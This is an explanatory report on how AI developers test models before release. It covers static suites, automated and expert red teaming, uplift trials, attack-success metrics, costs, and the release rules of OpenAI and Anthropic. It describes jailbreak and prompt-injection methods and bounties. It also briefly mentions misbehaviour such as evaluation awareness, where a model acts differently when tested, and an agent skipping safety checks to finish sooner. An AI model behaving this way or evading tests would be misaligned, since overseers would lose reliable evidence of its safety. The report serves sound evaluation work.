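# Automated safety tests and expert red teaming in decisions to release AI models

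## The tests run on an AI model before release

Companies that build large AI models test them before releasing them to the public. Some tests measure quality, such as whether a model writes working code. Safety tests look for ways the model could do harm, such as by supplying dangerous knowledge, failing to hold to its protections when a user tries to get around them, or doing something damaging that nobody requested. The developer then decides whether to release the model, when, and with which restrictions. The tests that inform this decision range from automated scripts to weeks of work by specialists, and their cost varies just as widely.

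Much of this work is called red teaming. The term comes from the US military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In AI it has come to mean almost any organised search for a system's failures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) uses it for searches by both people and other AI systems, which is one reason that saying only that a company "red-teamed" its model tells a reader little about how the model was tested.

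### What a tester wants to know

Testers can examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and its behaviour. If the concern is that a model could help an untrained person through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a capability test checks whether the model knows enough to help. A safeguard test checks whether the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits with which the developer tries to prevent misuse hold. A test of behaviour, which researchers also call propensity, checks what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, for instance whether a model that runs a laboratory's software skips a safety check to finish sooner. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensity from capability and judge that current methods measure neither reliably.

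Safeguards interfere with capability testing. If a model refuses every question about a procedure, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered them. Developers therefore often let testers use a version with few or no safeguards. OpenAI gave outside experts an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safety measures, as well as later versions with more, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). However, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that a model without its later training is awkward to use and may not show everything it can do, and that its replies are weak evidence of how safe the finished product will be.

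A particular difficulty with tests of behaviour is evaluation awareness, where a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently.

### The kinds of test, by human effort

A static test suite is a set of automatically scored prompts or tasks that doesn't change in response to the model's replies. If the concern is a laboratory procedure, a developer might write several hundred exam questions about it. A program scores the answers against a key, and the percentage correct is evidence of the model's capability. Or the developer might write several hundred requests for instructions. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, labels each reply as complying or refusing, and the percentage of refusals is evidence of how well the safeguards work. OpenAI built suites of such requests for GPT-4, covering hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and used them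 to compare successive versions of the model during training.

Automated red teaming replaces the fixed list with an AI system that attacks the model and adapts its attempts to the replies. The attacking model is given a goal, in this case to obtain a usable account of the procedure. It writes a request, the target model replies, a scoring model grades the reply, and the attacker changes its approach based on the grade. After many rounds, the developer has a failure rate and a collection of exchanges in which the safeguards failed. The process does not check whether the instructions would work in a laboratory.

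In expert red teaming, skilled people search freely for failures or dangerous abilities. A biologist might work through a laboratory procedure with the model, as a student would with a supervisor, and notice that it has supplied a practical detail missing from textbooks, or that a step it gave confidently would ruin the experiment. The red teamers also do most of the scoring. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI's outside red teamers typically record the exchange, a level of risk and their reasons for choosing that level, so the result is more like a set of documented cases than a percentage. Finding no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe, because red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources, as Bengio and colleagues note.

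An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a risky task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without a model's help. It directly tests what other people could do with the model's answers, which even a good biologist's report leaves open. To test the laboratory worry, the organisers would recruit untrained people, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and ask everyone to carry out a safe procedure that requires similar skills. Assessors would then mark the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. If 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups that small, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 points, which includes both negligible and alarming effects.

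A third-party evaluator, a private or governmental organisation outside the developer, can use any of these methods. To examine the concern about laboratory work, it supplies its own questions, models that attack the one being tested, or biologists. It scores the results itself and reports to the developer and sometimes to the public. The evaluation depends heavily on the developer, which usually controls which version of the model the evaluator sees and how much time the evaluator gets with it.

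### Two things called "automated"

A company that reports "automated safety tests" may have run a static suite, an AI attacker or both. Knowing which is useful because the two methods fail in different ways.

A fixed test suite covers only the failures that somebody had already thought of. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, red teamers found that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A test for this is easy to write once the problem is known. The questions in a public suite can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorized the answers.

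AI models used to attack other models tend to settle on a narrow range of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model at DeepMind write questions that might provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. Simple sampling produced half a million questions, of which 3.7%, or more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacking model with a reward for provoking such replies. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. OpenAI described the same tendency in 2024, reporting that automated attackers either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed. To counter this, it added a reward for attacks that differed from earlier ones.

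Adaptive methods seem to find more unsafe behaviour than fixed lists of tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a test generator called ASTRAL that found substantially more than static suites did. That is a second-hand report, and adaptive methods can still miss unsafe behaviour. Because a poor AI attacker makes any model look safe, withstanding one shows only that the model resisted that particular attacker.

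### Attack success rate and saturation

Tests of safeguards usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack gets the forbidden result. The two measures can give very different figures. Suppose a request for a forbidden laboratory procedure gets through once in a hundred tries. A tester who counts attempts will report 1%. If the tester instead counts a scenario as lost after at least one success in *n* tries, the probability of losing it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 98% for 392 tries.

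In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticized a published study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival method. The study counted the best of 392 replies per request for its own attack but only one reply for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models, fifty times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. That is close to the 88% achieved on the same model by the best of 17 jailbreaks (prompts or settings designed to get past safeguards) in an earlier study, which used a slightly different scorer.

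For deliberate misuse, the scenario count is more informative than the attempt count, provided the tester reports how many tries it allowed, because somebody who wants the procedure can keep asking. The attempt count indicates how much effort that would take. At a 1% success rate, it would take about a hundred tries on average.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the scorer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated scorers the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The automated scorers' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One scorer counted refusals as successes because they mentioned bombs, another overlooked fake news, and the two disagreed about which model was weaker. One person's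 labels are a weak standard, and Wan and colleagues decline to call them ground truth, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is an error regardless.

A scorer with good average accuracy can also mislead. Let α be the true success rate of the attacks, *t* the share of successful attacks that the scorer catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 50%, and a scorer that is 80% accurate on each. Because *t* and *f* differ between the systems, the scorer reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

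Capability suites also become less useful through saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 benchmarks, the standard suites on which developers compare their models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, then converted the result, *R*, into an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. In 29 of the 60, the index was 0.7 or higher, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 of its standard error. Older suites and those with fewer questions were more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether secrecy helps.

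The index can also be high when all the leading models are stuck at a mediocre score, so models have not mastered all 29 tests. Once every new model scores near the top of a test of dangerous knowledge, such as an exam on the laboratory procedure, the test can no longer show that any of them lacks that knowledge, or how far their knowledge exceeds what the test covers.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the safety tests on an AI model before its release. They describe the tests and results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Since the developer writes the card, it largely decides what goes in. Bengio and colleagues note that companies do not disclose much of what they learn from their internal evaluations.

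Governments have set up their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British technology ministry. The best-known private evaluators include METR, which focuses on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and similar behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI invites independent experts to test its models because this reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest and makes the results easier to trust.

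### How the practice grew, 2022 to 2024

The DeepMind experiment of February 2022 used a language model as the attacker instead of relying on test questions written by people. Most testing at the time was manual, and the large campaigns that followed also relied on people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers for Anthropic, who made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers were not experts, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. One of Anthropic's safety measures was to show the model sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each exchange. Static tests had indicated that this worked, but the crowdworkers found models with the samples not significantly harder to break than models without them.

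OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 early in 2022, and that August it began recruiting experts to test GPT-4. More than 50 people took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and law. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls this work "expert red teaming" and says that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. Automated test suites ran alongside the experts' work. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

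In August 2023, members of the public red-teamed AI models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023) calls it the first public event of its kind in a White House account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. About 2,244 people exchanged more than 165,000 messages with models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

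By November 2024 OpenAI was describing human and automated testing as parts of one process. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company uses outside experts to discover new risks, attack existing safeguards, supply knowledge it lacks and add independence. For the o1 models, scientists tested how well the system developed biological protocols and how it handled laboratory safety. OpenAI then turns the testers' findings into repeatable tests. Red teamers found gaps in how the image generator DALL·E 3 handled misleading pictures, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system correctly refused or rewrote each request.

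Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of expert red teaming. A campaign tests the model as it is at the time, and developers keep changing models after release. As models grow more knowledgeable, fewer people are qualified to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Because red teaming also takes a great deal of time and money, Ahmad and colleagues consider it critical to turn human findings into cheap automated tests wherever possible.

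## What each kind of test costs

If a test costs *F* to build and *m* to run on each model, testing *n* models costs *F* + *nm*. Automated suites usually have a high fixed cost and a low cost per model. Expert red teaming costs less to set up, but the experts have to start again with each model. Tests require computing power and hours of specialists' work, and they take weeks to complete. Some also need materials that are hard to buy.

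### Running a suite that already exists

Exam questions are cheap to run. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. In September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). At those prices, a 500-question exam with 200 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer would have cost about $39.

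Testing agents costs more because these models work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and can use hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. They cut the running time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. None of the nine benchmarks is a safety test, but tests of whether an agent can do something dangerous work in much the same way.

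The cost of running a benchmark once varies enormously. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, a single run cost between $7.80 and $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The cost depends on the model and its scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and manages the steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, costs several hundred dollars, and that a run of a related benchmark costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model. These figures are uncertain, since *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that costs on a public leaderboard differed from standardized estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

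Testers also need to run each test more than once. Hugging Face cites an agent benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Researchers have cut the computing needed for a large static suite of exam questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. To make a release decision, however, a developer has to know whether its model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A ranking alone doesn't show this, because the second-ranked model could be above or below the threshold.

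Saving on computing can also make a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a private evaluator, gave models far larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the higher limit, attempts cost around $10 on average and never as much as $60, though a few of Irregular's hardest tasks approached $100. AISI attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats. At the $10 average, five attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $5,000.

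According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites an AISI paper in which one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a simulated attack on a company network used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and lasted around ten hours. At that rate, a single attempt at a task that needs a billion tokens would cost about $800, or about $4,000 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which Bowley lists at five times the price per token.

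Falling prices offset some of this. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of between nine and 900 each year. Safety testers benefit little, because they need to know what the newest models can do with a generous budget. Cottier thought thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

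### Building one

Good test questions are expensive to write. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions for virologists, cost $0.4 million to create, and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks, so many suites include human baselines. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for agents, biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience received $200 per finished task and had up to five hours for each, which is $40 an hour for anyone who used all the time. Software engineers earn more. METR's early 2025 advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour.

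*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 2,529 hours of such work, from more than 800 attempts. If everyone had been paid on the advertised terms, this would have cost about $250,000 to $630,000. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the actual payments aren't public, and it excludes recruitment and task design. Preparation can also add hours. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems and human experts, paid 24 researchers to each spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before the task began.

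As models improve, the tasks have to get longer, so each human baseline takes more hours of work. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the new suite included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest.

Some tests need materials that are expensive and hard to buy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, said that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing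 began, and each would become useless for the test once anyone published it. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. This would save the purchase price, but the tester would then depend on the abilities of the model being tested.

### Paying experts to search

The main expense in expert red teaming is skilled time, and developers sometimes buy little of it. Clarke (2026), in *Beyond manual red teaming*, writes that experts may get as little as ten hours to explore an entire domain of misuse. Clarke leads safety work at Faculty, a company that tests models for developers. Ten hours would cost $1,000 before bonuses at the rate METR advertised for engineers. A serious campaign costs far more because it needs many specialists for many days, and people to recruit them, arrange secure access and review their findings.

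Faculty built a tool to get more testing out of each hour of an expert's time. It writes opening questions, holds the conversations with the model and scores them, and the expert can take over at any point. Seven biologists compared it with an ordinary chat window. They had a median of five conversations per session by hand, and hundreds across their sessions with the tool. Clarke concludes that the bottleneck then moves from generating conversations to interpreting them. The biologists had mixed feelings about trusting the automatic scores.

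AISI had the same problem when it used AI to look for security faults in one of its own computing environments. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, but a budget listing only tokens would have missed most of the cost, which was human time. One method, in which a model analysed the source code, was easy to set up but took more human time than any other, because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise.

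When a developer offers a prize for jailbreaks, it owes no prize money if nobody succeeds, so the searchers bear the risk of a fruitless search. The developer still has to vet applicants and judge entries. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a set challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. These amounts roughly indicate how much a developer thinks finding one serious flaw in its safeguards is worth. They are of little use for estimating total spending, because the companies don't disclose which submissions they accept.

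### Running a trial with people

An uplift trial needs participants, supervision and a workspace. The largest public trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The novices earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. They attended 37 sessions each on average, or about 22,600 hours in total across the group.

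The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four over a year. METR, whose staff helped run it, argues that this is comparable to the cost of a leading benchmark and that the main shortage is of people who can organize such studies. It adds that most of the cost is fixed, since it is easy to give recruited participants another model. That is true only for models available while the trial is running. Participants who have spent eight weeks learning laboratory work are no longer novices, so testing a model released the following spring would require new participants, and the organizers would save only on the design.

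Even an expensive trial can give an imprecise answer. The organizers had expected 18.8% of the participants without AI models to complete the core tasks, and 40.4% of those with them. About 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap 90% of the time, but only nine of the 153 participants finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Harder and more realistic tasks therefore need more participants for the success rate to be informative.

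Trials run on computers don't need a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people work through written questions over two months and another 47 typically do one programming task each, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They don't report what the trials cost. They note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, which is affordable but leaves the results very uncertain.

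### Automated attackers

Automated red teaming can be cheap, as when a developer prompts an existing model to attack a new one, or among the most expensive safety work a developer does. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attack model, against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), this took computing on the scale of some of the company's largest runs of post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a product. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call it the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of language models. Neither source gives a dollar figure.

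Each reuse of GPT-Red saves money, because OpenAI can run it against the next model without hiring anyone. Only part of the spending on GPT-Red counts as testing, since it also produced the attacks OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. That training made GPT-Red less useful as a test, because GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of its direct attacks. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers.

### Published figures

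Each amount below covers the item described, which is seldom the whole cost of a test. The dates are publication dates, except for the 2022 HELM figures.

| Kind of test | What the figure covers | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static suite, building | Virology Capabilities Test | about $0.4 million | Feb 2026 | METR |
| Static suite, building | LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Feb 2026 | METR |
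| Static suite, running | HELM, a broad language benchmark, one model | $85 to $10,926 in fees | 2022 | Hugging Face |
| Agent suite, running | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 | Oct 2025 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Agent suite, running | One agent on eight benchmarks | median of about $800 | Mar 2026 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| Agent suite, running | PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers), one agent | about $9,500 | Apr 2026 | Hugging Face |
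| Agent suite, running | One attempt at a simulated network attack | about $80 and 10 hours | Apr 2026 | Bowley |
| Human baseline | One biology task, up to five hours | $200 | June 2026 | *ABC-Bench* |
| Human baseline | One hour of a software engineer's time | $100, plus up to $150 | early 2025 | METR |
| Expert red teaming | One domain of misuse, at the low end | 10 hours, no price given | June 2026 | Clarke |
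| Prize | Universal jailbreak in biology | $50,000 | July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Uplift trial, laboratory | 153 people for eight weeks | $1.9 million | Feb 2026 | METR |
| Uplift trial, computer | 57 people, up to 13 hours per task | no price given | Feb 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Automated red teaming | Training GPT-Red | no price given | July 2026 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Scarce input | One unpublished software flaw | $50,000 to $100,000 | July 2026 | Axios |

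The table doesn't include the total cost of an expert campaign before a major release, which is the figure most needed for a comparison. Developers rarely publish their evaluation budgets. Even for automated tests, Kapoor and colleagues complain that costs are seldom reported for agent evaluations, and AISI finds that evaluators don't consistently disclose their token limits. The public prices may also overstate what a developer spends on computing, since it doesn't pay the list price to run its own model.

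### When a suite pays for itself

The following example is hypothetical. Suppose that a suite costs $2 million to build and $20,000 to run on each model, including repeats and some checking by hand. An expert campaign costs $100,000 to set up and $500,000 per model, enough to pay 25 specialists $200 an hour for 100 hours each. Suppose too that the developer would be equally happy with either kind of evidence, which is often untrue. The costs are equal when

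*n* = (2,000,000 − 100,000) / (500,000 − 20,000) ≈ 3.96.

After three releases, the developer has spent $2.06 million on the suite, against $1.6 million for experts. After four, the totals are $2.08 million for the suite and $2.1 million for experts, so the suite is cheaper from the fourth release on. By the tenth, the suite has cost less than half as much as experts would have.

This assumes that the suite still works at the fourth release. If it saturates after three, the developer has paid $460,000 more than the experts would have charged and has no useful suite for the next model. Tests of dangerous capabilities can saturate quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates close to 100% on the longest tasks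 in one of AISI's suites, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A saturated suite can still test smaller, weaker models. But METR points out that much of the value of biology benchmarks lay in showing that models fell short of experts, and that models now beat most benchmarks within months. Spending more on a benchmark at the start may keep it useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks were more resistant to saturation, although the groups they compared also differed in age, which itself affects saturation.

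If the suite has to be renewed, it becomes cheaper than the experts much later. Suppose the developer in the example has to spend another $1 million on harder tasks after every three releases. The suite then first becomes cheaper at the ninth release. It is more expensive again at the tenth, when the next renewal is due, and stays cheaper from the eleventh onward.

The number of releases a suite can test before it needs renewal therefore matters more than the price of running it. If the suite lasts a year, a developer that releases a model every two months can use it six times for a total of $2.12 million, compared with $3.1 million for experts. A developer with one release a year would pay $2.02 million for the suite, compared with $600,000 for experts.

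## Which release decisions rest on automated tests and which on experts

OpenAI says it starts with automated tests because it releases models frequently. Frequent releases make automated tests the cheaper choice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, requires automated tests for every covered model and adds expert work if an internal committee wants more evidence. Anthropic's policy has no fixed sequence. The amount of expert work on a new Claude model depends mainly on whether Anthropic thinks it is more capable than the models it has already assessed. Under either policy, the company can release a model that experts haven't searched for dangerous abilities.

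### OpenAI's rule, step by step

The framework covers harms as large as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to them: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can produce a threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

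OpenAI first decides whether the framework covers a release. The framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Examples include every frontier model meant for the public, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and big changes to an existing model's availability, such as publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, settles unclear cases.

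OpenAI then runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every covered model. These automated tests measure a stand-in for the dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual danger threshold. One of the biology tests has 322 questions about virology experiments, and its indicative threshold is 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reached, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Because the tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI uses the most powerful settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

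The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If no test crossed its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. It may instead conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and needs the corresponding safeguards. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red teaming, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies or a third-party evaluator. The framework does not specify any result that requires a deep dive.

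The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from outside the company, advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. It also notes that OpenAI did not keep the previous version's promise of audits by independent third parties. The 2025 version provides for outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, which the critique calls "weaker but more honest".

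Under this rule, OpenAI can stop testing after a set of low scores. If a score is high, it can either accept that the model is dangerous and apply safeguards, or commission expert work that might show otherwise. The main check on low scores is a general intention to run "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, but the framework sets no interval for them.

OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better prompts and tools after release. According to the critique, ruling out a dangerous ability requires an upper bound, which OpenAI could get by adding a safety margin to the scores. The framework has no such margin, but OpenAI does make one adjustment in that direction by counting a model's refusals on biology tests as correct answers. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, its GPT-6 Astra model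 scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. This adjustment accounts for knowledge that the model withholds, but not for abilities that a better scaffold would bring out.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep pace with these updates. It also promised to continue expert deep dives.

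OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law and keeps the same order of testing. Automated tests come before every covered release, expert red teaming and outside evaluations provide additional evidence, and OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. The document adds that a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not necessarily mean that it has. OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach, and in September 2026 the company was using the same Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

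### Arguing from a model already tested

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic does not fix the deciding tests in advance and acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a risk analysis of a newly released model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

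Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, belongs to Anthropic's middle range, below the Opus and Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, the company tested the model's chemical and biological abilities with automated assessments only, without expert red teaming or uplift trials, because the model did not advance the frontier. People did attack the model in other ways, through outside red teaming and a bug bounty for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to hijack an agent.

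For known biological and chemical weapons, the exact scores had little influence on the release decision. Anthropic already treated weaker models as able to give significant help with these weapons, so it assumed the same of Sonnet 5 and applied the same kinds of safeguards. According to the card, whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once it has the necessary safeguards. An expensive trial probably would not have changed what Anthropic did.

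The threshold for novel weapons is much higher. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists who could guide such a project. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, would give only limited help to people who couldn't already develop such weapons, but it was unsure how far the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. It found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on the automated tests and repeated the same conclusion, with the same uncertainty about both models.

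Anthropic used the same argument for AI research. It had judged that Mythos 5, its most capable model, could not yet automate that work. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 could not do so either and skipped the internal survey that would otherwise have been part of the evidence.

This argument can be sound. If model A is below a threshold and model B is no more capable than A in the relevant way, B is also below the threshold. But the conclusion depends on whether the original assessment of A was correct and whether the tests rank models by the ability that matters.

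The AI research case looks strong on the second count. Sonnet 5 was behind Mythos 5 on all five tests in the card, often by a wide margin. In one test, where a model has to speed up the training of a small language model, Sonnet 5 achieved an average speedup of 26 times and Mythos 5 of 70 times. Most of these tests have saturated for Anthropic's best models, but they still separate those models from weaker ones.

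The biology results are more mixed. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a virology exam (0.45 against 0.47), but it mostly did better than both Opus models at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. "Comparable" is a fair summary, but it is less reassuring than "weaker" would be, especially if Opus 4.8 was itself close to the threshold. Anthropic describes success on its biological design tests as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability. A low score is therefore evidence that a model lacks the ability, but experts are needed to judge whether a high-scoring model has it.

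Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss gradual gains. Suppose that each of five successive models is 10% more capable than the last on some agreed measure. None looks significantly better than its predecessor, yet the fifth is 61% more capable than the original model. A developer can avoid this problem by always comparing new models with the last one it assessed in full. Anthropic did this for AI research by referring back to its direct assessment of Mythos 5. Its policy doesn't require this, because an analysis in any earlier system card counts as part of the baseline, but the company could notice the accumulated change through its regular risk reports.

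For models that do advance the frontier, Anthropic describes a broader process that includes automated tests, uplift trials, expert red teaming by third parties and other outside assessments. The definition of the novel-weapons threshold helps explain why, since it depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist throughout a long project, which is hard to test using questions with an answer key.

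OpenAI also compares new models with ones it has already assessed. On September 22, 2026, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra. It placed both below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because it found in automated tests that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already placed below Critical, and that Luna did worse. On a test of recently disclosed software flaws, GPT-6 Sol built working attacks at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did, compared with 31.5% for Astra.

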